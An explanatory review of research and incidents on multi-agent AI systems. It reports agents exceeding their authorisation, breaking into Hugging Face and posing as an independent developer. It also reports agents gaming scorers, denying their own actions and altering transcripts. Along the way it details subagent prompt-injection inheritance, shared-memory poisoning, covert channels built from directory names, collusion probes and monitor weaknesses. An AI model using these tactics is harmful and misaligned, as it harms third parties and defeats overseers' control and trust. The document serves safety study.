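*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) showed that a subagent in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can act on an instruction given to its parent. The researchers told the main agent to read a shared file and report its contents whenever a user mentioned a particular word. They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history, without mentioning the word or the file. When a user said the word to the subagent, it read the file and reported its contents. The researchers had changed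 the contents in the meantime, so the subagent must have opened the file rather than repeated something from the parent's memory.

The subagent inherited a rule for using access it already had. By default, OpenClaw gave subagents all tools, including those for running commands and working with files, except a few for managing conversations. The demonstration therefore doesn't show two agents combining permissions. But somebody who could talk only to the joke-telling subagent could have used the rule to obtain a file that the subagent had no reason to read for its job.

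Cai and colleagues point out that removing a malicious instruction from a parent agent does not remove it from existing subagents, which keep their earlier copies. They demonstrated a related problem with a shared file. The main agent checked that the file was safe and recorded that result, while a subagent changed the contents. Neither agent was informed of what the other had done, so the file was still marked "verified safe" afterwards. An agent that relied on this record would have trusted contents that nobody had checked.

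In another demonstration, the main agent created two subagents to track the price of Bitcoin. A user told one of them to stop the other, and it did so without asking the main agent. The same method could stop a subagent assigned to watch for leaks, making leaks less likely to be reported.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the problems with models from five other companies, and attribute the problems to the framework's design. They do not report how often each attack succeeds. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start subagents with a description of their role instead of the parent's whole memory, so a malicious instruction spreads only if the parent includes it in the description.

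### Writing to shared memory through other agents

In the experiments so far, the attacker mostly gained the ability to read data or run programs. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, showed how an agent without permission to write to a shared memory can still change its contents.

In one experiment, teams of three agents discussed questions and agreed on answers. When a team answered correctly, the system saved the discussion and later showed it to the team as useful experience for similar questions. One malicious member helped the team answer an early question correctly, but added a false claim about a different question that it knew would come later. It worded the claim as an exception that applied only to the later question, so the claim didn't interfere with the current answer. The system then saved the whole discussion, including the false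 claim.

The system saved only discussions that led to correct answers, so the malicious agent needed the team to succeed. The honest members therefore unknowingly helped store the claim, and the memory system acted as the confused deputy by using its own permission to write what the malicious agent had supplied. At least one discussion containing the claim entered the memory in about 95% or more of cases.

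Ahn and Chang then measured how often a team changed a correct answer to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The agents ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from OpenAI, and answered 100 questions from each of three standard tests.

| What the attacker did | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the false claim directly, with nothing in memory | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
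| Planted the claim in memory, then left the team | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Planted the claim, then told the team to apply it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The same claim was much more persuasive when it came from the team's records than when one member made it directly. Ahn and Chang suggest that agents question another agent's claim more readily than a record saved from a past success. The attack was weakest on reasoning questions, where the agents could work out the answer themselves.

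A more selective memory system, G-Memory, reduced the full attack's success rate to between 22% and 40%. It retrieved a planted discussion in just over half of the cases where one had been saved. With G-Memory, a planted record alone was less effective on common misconceptions than a direct claim (13.9% against 25.3%).

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports that agents relying only on shared memory almost always repeat a false entry that nothing else contradicts. Several methods for screening new entries, including votes and judgements by another model, admitted false claims that had been reworded or labelled as coming from an authoritative source. Only a rule based on the type of source kept the rate of false claims low while still letting the agents answer questions.

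How a system loads its memory affects how long an attack lasts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that malicious instructions saved in one session influenced later sessions in both OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes adds its saved memory to the start of every session, so the agent sees a planted instruction whether or not it is relevant. OpenClaw's agent sees a saved memory only if it runs a search that finds it.

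An instruction can spread between assistants even when their memories are separate. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with their own assistant. The assistants could not read one another's memories or message one another, but their users exchanged documents. The researchers placed a malicious instruction in one document. An assistant that read it could save the instruction and include it in a later document, which another person's assistant would then read.

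In larger simulations, the instruction reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, even with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, and passed through as many as eight in a row. The documents had become a shared store, although nobody had designed them as one. Assistants tended to shorten or reword the instruction when they saved it, so in the main version of the attack, the attacker had them send each new document to an outside service that restored the original text. When access to outside services is blocked, the instruction deteriorates as it passes from one assistant to the next.

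These assistants belonged to different users, so the rates may not apply to subagents working on one task. Subagents usually exchange files more often, but many do not run long enough to carry an instruction from one job to another.

### Errors that spread without an attacker

A shared store can also mislead agents even when nobody intends it to. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly retrieved records from a store, answered a question and saved its answer as a new record. After the initial state, the agent itself wrote every false record, in good faith, based on what it had read, yet the store became as much as 99% false. No attacker had planted anything, so a program that searches for planted material would have found nothing. The experiment used only one agent, but several agents that reuse one another's answers could produce the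 same cycle.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports a test with three agents and a shared store that still contained a revoked policy. One agent had to carry out a task and record what it did. Another, the reviewer, independently looked up what the policy required. The reviewer's question was worded differently so that it might find different records and catch the first agent's mistake.

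That hope largely failed. In 810 runs with nine models, an average of 1.32 of the three agents made an unsafe decision. The average was still 1.23 when the first agent kept no record of its actions, so the main cause was that the agents were separately finding the same revoked policy. A reviewer that reads from the same store as the agent it checks can therefore repeat that agent's error without any contact between them. When the researchers filtered revoked records out of every agent's search results, no agent made an unsafe decision in any of the 810 runs.

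## Experiments on whether agents form coalitions

Some researchers have tested whether agents form an alliance when given the opportunity but no harmful aim. The results depended heavily on how the researchers described the opportunity, and some groups of agents behaved badly without forming an alliance.

### A private channel within a team

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a cooperative task and let two members talk privately. In one version, each agent represents a software engineer and claims at most one job from a list. The team earns points for finishing jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points when an agent takes a job it is bad at or two agents claim the same job. Each agent knows only its own skills and free time, so the agents have to talk to divide the jobs well.

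This is a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some of the choices, and the team's reward is a sum of smaller functions that each depend on a few of those choices. Because the reward is a formula, the researchers can calculate what an agent would have received if it had chosen differently. An agent's regret is

δᵢ = (the most agent i could have received by changing only its own choice) − (what it received),

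and

coalition advantage = (mean regret of the other agents) − (mean regret of the coalition).

Suppose a team of four finishes with these invented results:

| Agent | Received | Best available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coalition member | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Second coalition member | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| First outsider | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Second outsider | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The outsiders' mean regret is 3 and the coalition's is 1, so the coalition advantage is 2. Two agents can get a positive score by luck, so Nakamura and colleagues compared each run with a matched run that had no private channel. They picked the two agents at random, described the channel neutrally and left the cooperative instructions unchanged.

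Across 19 models, the channel changed agents' messages more than their actions. Another language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51. Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no reliable effect. It rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce. In a larger test of GPT-4.1 mini, coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30), but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high.

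Even the rise in collusive talk is hard to interpret. In a published example, one agent privately tells another which poster job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is ordinary teamwork. The design also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of more opportunity to talk. With the private channel, the collusion rating rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote long messages, but did not change for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote short ones.

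Agents colluded much more clearly when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. Coalition advantage then rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least one point in 15. But some agents colluded only "on paper", planning together without gaining anything. Agents running Kimi K2 did no better even when they chose first and had better choices available. When agents had a private channel but weren't told to collude, larger models generally gained less from it than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in all three environments tested, with or without the instruction to collude.

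A coalition's success also depended on which agents were in it. In a simulated hospital, one agent controlled the supplies that every department needed. When the researchers told coalitions to favour themselves without hurting the overall result, those that included this agent had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.2 to 0.32 for coalitions of ordinary departments. The company's payroll reader, B, is in a similar position because every coalition needs it.

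Nakamura and colleagues also tested a monitor that read the private channel and announced any side agreement to the whole team. In 40 pairs of runs where they had told agents to collude, the monitor reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42.

### Offers of a secret advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), agents could choose whether to use a secret tool, whereas the agents in those teams were given a private channel without a choice. Four agents played either a bluffing card game or a game about harvesting apples from a shared orchard. The researchers offered one agent either a private channel or a set of strategic hints. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. In the standard offer, the researchers told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the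 other players. Agents could refuse without penalty.

Ten of 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Many alliances still failed to form because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude as their partner for the hints, and Claude turned them down. In those cases one refusal stopped the collusion, as Drexler predicted, but only because the rejected agent did not look for another partner.

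The refusals depended on the wording. Both models that had refused often accepted a neutral offer that still described the tool as private and exclusive but left out the language about unfairness. Four newer models showed the same pattern.

| Model | Channel, "unfair" offer | Channel, neutral offer | Hints, "unfair" offer | Hints, neutral offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
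| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Acceptance fell when the offer raised explicit ethical concerns. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always refused, although three small models still accepted most of the time. Without the instruction to win, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, but still always accepted the channel.

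Zeng and Rudzicz found that agents given a tool used it, though they tested only small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the card game, players with a private channel showed each other their cards and agreed not to challenge each other's bluffs. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% without the tools to 30.7% with the channel, and their average score rose from about 10 points per game to 32.

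These results are good evidence that many models will take a secret advantage over other agents in a game. They are weaker evidence about protected data, because no rule forbade using the tools. An agent could reasonably treat the offer as part of the game, whereas B and C would have to ignore a limit their operator had set. But the models' sensitivity to wording could matter there too. An agent that refuses to leak salaries might agree to "put the pay details in the handoff file", even though the action is the same.

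Zeng and Rudzicz also asked agents whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 cases, agents that had accepted a secret tool denied it, almost always when the questioner could see the agent's own report but not the record of its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time under that condition, though it also often denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone. Claude Opus 5 never denied it. An investigator at the company should therefore rely on logs instead of asking B and C what they did.

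### Longer interactions

Most of these games were short, and agents that meet repeatedly have more time to develop an understanding. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. The prompts explained how to send private messages but gave no hint to coordinate, and agents could stay silent. The agents still fixed prices. However, sellers have an obvious reason to fix prices, while subagents working for one orchestrator usually gain nothing from one another's success.

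A Google DeepMind experiment is closer to ordinary teamwork. According to Import AI (2026), 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to solve 71 mathematics problems under a system prompt that forbade cheating. Some agents learned to cheat, and cheating then spread suddenly through the group. Other agents tried to counter the cheaters but lacked the tools to stop them. The cheaters could have been imitating one another without any agreement to cheat.

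The company Emergence AI ran simulated worlds for much longer. Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026) describes five worlds, each with ten agents, that ran for just over two weeks without human interference. Some agents turned to theft and intimidation, and some of the societies collapsed. Verdict reports that different models behaved very differently under identical rules. These worlds show that long-run behaviour is hard to predict from the rules, but they provide little evidence about whether subagents would join forces to reach data. Theft by one agent is not a coalition, and agents that must survive for weeks in a simulated society have motives that a subagent with a ten-minute job lacks.

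### Unsafe teams without collusion

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone because nobody takes responsibility for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers running the same Claude model. The programmers shared a workspace but could not message one another.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 would cost $500 each, bringing the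 average to at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other.

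Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Team members were less likely to test the complete program, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else. To test how much of the gap these behaviours explained, Srinivasan and colleagues estimated each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team before and after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

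| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | After accounting for those behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is reasonable evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

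The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead responsible for the safety of the whole system. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers asked them to look for safety problems.

Diffusion of responsibility could cause the payroll leak without collusion. B might assume that whoever sends reports will remove the salaries, while C assumes that anything in the notes is safe to send. The safety lead used as a remedy in the experiment could modify any file. If the company gave a lead the same power, that lead might be able to both read the payroll table and write to the outbox, which the company's rule forbids any one agent to do. A lead that could only block messages would avoid this.

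### Agents that fought one another

If agents running the same model tended to side with one another, they should do so even when their instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested such a conflict by assigning three instances of the same Claude model to translate one Python program, each into a different programming language. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, the agents did not at first know about one another, and each episode lasted four hours.

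*When AI Agents Clash* reports that the agents often fought. They noticed changes that interfered with their work, assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and escalated to measures such as disabling one another's accounts. The researchers called this a "multiagent turf war".

This counts against the idea that copies of a model automatically form an alliance. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument about cooperation, because that argument makes an exception for agents with nearly opposite goals, and only one of the three translations could end up in place. Fighting was not the only outcome. The title of *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) refers to an agreement among the agents that did not serve the people they worked for.

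In the turf war, agents also controlled access without forming a coalition. Disabling an account is a way of administering the data, because it changes who can reach it. Each agent could apparently do this alone, so the result is a warning about giving several agents broad rights on one machine.

### When the prize is protected data

The agents in these experiments competed for points, easier jobs or control of a program. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent tried to get protected data from another. The target agent could read a file containing a secret, such as a token for deploying software, but its operator had told it never to share the secret. The other agent needed the secret but could not open the file, so it could only ask for it in a shared channel, for up to 20 rounds.

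The target leaked the secret in 66 of 152 episodes when it ran Qwen3-32B and in 146 of 238 when it ran gpt-oss-20b. No target leaked it when the other agent never asked for it. In one episode the target refused four times, citing its operator's rule, and then posted the token when the other agent described the request as a routine handoff. gpt-oss-20b refused requests that named the token, so the other agent asked it to copy a whole block of settings, which included the token, into a shared file. This resembles the route through the company's notes.

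Raghav's experiment tests relaying, but the target could have read and posted the secret without help, so the two agents did not combine permissions. The second agent contributed only persuasion, and its instructions gave it a reason to seek the secret. Both target models were fairly small, and all six scenarios followed the same template. The leak rates therefore measure how these models respond to persistent requests, but don't estimate how often agents would start making them.

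None of these experiments gave subagents complementary permissions over a shared store and tested whether they would discover that they could combine those permissions. Such a test would be easy to build. Researchers could give the company's four agents an ordinary reporting job that is easier to finish with individual salaries, and vary whether the agents know the rule, share a model or have a private channel. So far, the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that agents often accept secret advantages and give in to one another's requests, but that their willingness to do so changes greatly with wording and incentives.

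### Detecting collusion from inside the model

Agents can collude without writing anything suspicious, so some researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to recognise a pattern in these numbers. Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random guilty case than to a random innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

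For *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which some members were told to collude. They then tested the probes on blackjack games in which agents signaled secretly about the cards. The best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committees. The probes worked less well where collusion emerged without instructions. In one such environment, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor reading the text would have had little to find.

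The probes could have reached their near-perfect scores simply by recognising an instruction to collude, since every colluder in the training data had received one and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the instruction and refused it.

| What the probe had to distinguish | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers, with the method of Rose and colleagues | 0.46 |
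| Colluders from refusers, after training on refusers | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed from the agents' context | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to join from those that refused, instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into them from honest agents, no instruction | 0.995 |

Activations therefore contain some information about an agent's decision, but much less than the first results suggested. The probe trained on free choices caught only 45% of collusion attempts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of honest cases.

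Raghav's probe had the more limited task of predicting whether an agent's next output would contain the secret. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.98. With a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless steps, it caught 82% of leaks, while a commercial text monitor with no special training caught 26% at a similar false-alarm rate. But a simple word-counting classifier trained on the same examples scored 0.96, so most of the improvement came from the training examples, not from looking inside the model.

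A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for an agent that takes many steps. If the alarms were independent, an agent would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm over 20 harmless steps. Raghav found that stopping an agent at any alarm would halt most harmless episodes. The probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, because it had mainly learned to recognise when an agent was about to disclose something. Whether a disclosure is forbidden depends on who may read the data, so a monitor would need to get that information from the system's permissions.

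## Cases observed in running systems

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents began cooperating without anyone having planned it, which led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorization. In the experiments, by contrast, researchers decided which agents could talk to one another and what the agents stood to gain.

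### Notes in a package store

OpenAI runs much of its training and testing in sandboxes, and for some tasks the sandboxes have no internet access. Agents in these sandboxes still need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial program that stores software packages. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and many agents used the same credential to access it. In most settings, OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

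The earliest known file that an agent wrote to the store dates from April 20. On May 8, another agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the store. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

Four days later, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. On May 13, agents exploring the store began to find such notes. More agents added requests and replies, and the notes became a message board.

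The agents built this board without exploiting any software flaw. The shared credential let them leave files where others could read them, so the store worked like the shared notes N in the company's assistant.

By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. The board continued to operate.

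### Administrator access and the July repair

In June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. On June 26, one agent taking the test used the shared credential and another flaw in Artifactory to obtain an administrator's credential. A second agent used that credential to create a lasting account. The agents could now administer the store as well as read from and write to it. Over the next eight days, they ran their own programs on it and shared commands, results and credentials on the board.

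A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents put the store out of service.

OpenAI then found the unauthorized account and took the store offline. On July 5 and 6, it removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and started a fresh copy of the store. This also erased the message board, whose importance the leaders handling the incident did not yet understand. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

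### A board made of directory names

The repair removed the credential agents had used to write notes, but the new store still let them create directories without a credential, and other agents could see the directory names. On July 8, agents began using these names as a covert channel for messages.

Two boards appeared that day. An agent started the second about five hours after the first, without knowing that the first existed. It had concluded that its ExploitGym task was impossible, noticed other agents using the store, and created a directory with a request for help as its name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the second board, which became the main one.

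Agents repeatedly discovered the same kind of channel, which supports the worry that copies of a model could find one another without a prior agreement. About 95% of the agents involved in the later attack ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many messages were so short that they would have been hard for an outsider to understand, but other agents often understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could fill in the missing context because they were running the same or similar models on similar tasks.

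OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. The directory names held whole files as well as short notes. Wijk and colleagues identified about 5,900 files across 1.05 million entries, an average of 179 entries per file.

The agents also developed a division of labour, and one became an orchestrator although OpenAI had not appointed one. This agent had the same task as the board's founder but a larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and began assigning work to others. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that could be traced to it.

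The agents later adopted other conventions, including personal mailboxes and messages telling others to hold off or vetoing a plan, but these worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when nobody answered. The board also had no way to confirm who had written a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages that day.

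### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Agents hoped Hugging Face held solutions to their tasks or clues about how ExploitGym was scored. The next day, an agent obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service. Other agents reproduced the method, and hundreds left other projects to join the attack.

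About 700 agents eventually took part. Wijk and colleagues separately examined 533 agents active on the board during this period and found that over 90% quickly joined the attack. Together, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to one group of connected machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Many agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. An alarm drew attention to the store on July 19, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day.

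Earlier agents had left material for making administrator credentials in a part of the shared store that anyone could read. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups did not need to communicate or agree on anything, because the earlier agents had left everything the later ones needed. An investigator who examined only the later test would have missed part of the coalition.

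### Whether any agent could have done it alone

Many of OpenAI's agents started with the same credential for the store. Merging their rows in an access matrix would therefore have added little or no access, unlike merging the rows of B and C in the company's assistant. The agents mostly gave one another knowledge, computing time and newly obtained credentials.

The agents' creation of the administrator account was a serious security failure, but it probably did not require more than one agent. One agent obtained the administrator's credential and another used it to create the account. The first agent had already completed the escalation and could presumably have created the account itself.

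It is harder to tell whether an agent could have gained internet access alone in May. The agent that tried to reach the internet through the store on May 8 failed, while later agents succeeded using information from the board. This suggests that the shared information mattered, but one failed attempt doesn't show that every lone agent would have failed.

The Hugging Face credentials spread in a similar way. In one case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The agent that first obtained the credential could presumably have read those rows too, but posting it on the board gave the same access to any agent that could read the message.

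The best candidate for a true coalition involved information about how ExploitGym was scored. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not watch the scoring and then use what it learned. Some agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. Several other agents helped prepare one of these attempts, which revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scoring program.

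An agent could collect the information only by submitting its answer, which ended its run before it could use the information. Another agent that was still running could use it, so together they could both collect and use it. This appears to be a coalition in the strict sense, although the agents combined the timing of their runs, not permissions that their operators had assigned.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the group of agents achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. They added that it is hard to be sure without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped. By July 13, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, which was its main aim.

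In an Anthropic experiment, coordinated agents found about as many software flaws as independent agents that processed the same amount of text, according to Anderson. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before defenders respond and can use each other's discoveries to decide where to look. The Hugging Face attack fits that description, but nobody has rerun it without the message board to test how much coordination helped.

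The incident also differs from ordinary subagent work. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and had to discover both a channel and one another, but some had days to explore, far longer than many subagents run. The incident is therefore better evidence that capable agents will use a shared store to help one another than of what typical subagents with different permissions would do.

### Why the agents took part

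Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked. A model labelled each agent's motives, and one agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
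| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with their own tests. That fits the earlier argument that an agent may cooperate improperly just to finish its job, without any lasting wish for power.

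Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. Some kept working on the Hugging Face attack for days after they had the answer. Cheating did not improve the agents' scores.

However, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments because the results would help others. One with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Even so, these cases weaken the argument that an agent has no reason to help others once its own task is over.

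Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another objected to running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, but changed its mind when an agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorization, although the sender had no authority to give it. An agent that can be persuaded this way is a potential confused deputy.

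OpenAI found that some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left without joining in. Others rejected particular tactics, such as emailing the owner of a private dataset from a compromised system. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Drexler's hope that one defector would expose a conspiracy depends on the defector reporting it.

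### Proposed causes

The most direct evidence concerns the difficulty of the tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw the agent is told to use. An agent given one of these programs had no proper way to succeed, and the agents rarely gave up. Other unsolved tasks may only have been very hard.

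Persistence made this worse. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to keep working and to collaborate. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to find the board and take part in it. They had more time to come across the board and to try improper methods after the proper ones had failed, but this pattern doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

Training may also have rewarded the behaviour directly. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had received rewards after cheating or tampering with their surroundings. The internal research model had also trained while the first message board was available. By July, its agents may have learned to treat the package store as a place to look for help.

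OpenAI suspects that training models to work as subagents also contributed. This training teaches models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised other channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

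This pattern is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not establish it. Persistence, rewards for cheating and training in collaboration were all present, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model that had not trained as a subagent. Anderson suggests that it would help to know how Anthropic trained its models, since some of Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission.

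### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI had turned off or left out many of the safeguards it uses with customers, partly to measure the models' full ability to attack software. In later tests, when OpenAI restored the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both findings come from OpenAI's own tests after the event. They suggest that the July attack is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would behave this way, but they don't rule out such behavior.

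Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI for their independent investigation. They examined activity from June 26 to July 13, but almost all their records came from July 7 or later, so the earlier history depends mainly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their published findings, but they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

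The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied for most of the analysis on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors, and could not rule out that they had missed other errors or that the agents had misled them. The agents under investigation had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

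Despite these problems, the existence and approximate size of the board are well established, because the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that created them. The labels for motives and the judgements about what a lone agent could have done are much less certain.

### Shared accounts and divided tasks

Agents running an Anthropic model also coordinated during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 10 of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to SecurityBrief UK, the testers had given the agents internet access and disabled the standard safety classifiers.

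Anderson reports that instances of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other attempts through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. As in the OpenAI case, agents in separate runs found a store that they could all reach. Sharing an account is also a form of relaying, since one agent acts with a credential that another obtained. But an agent that could create its own GitHub account gained little access by borrowing one, so this is weak evidence that the group could reach more than any member could alone.

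In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project. When the maintainer did not accept the code, the agent created a second account, posed as an independent developer and endorsed its own submission. The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused it, according to the institute's account quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

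A single agent controlled both accounts that supported the code, so it looked like two developers, and a rule requiring approval from two accounts would have counted it twice. According to a passage of the institute's technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

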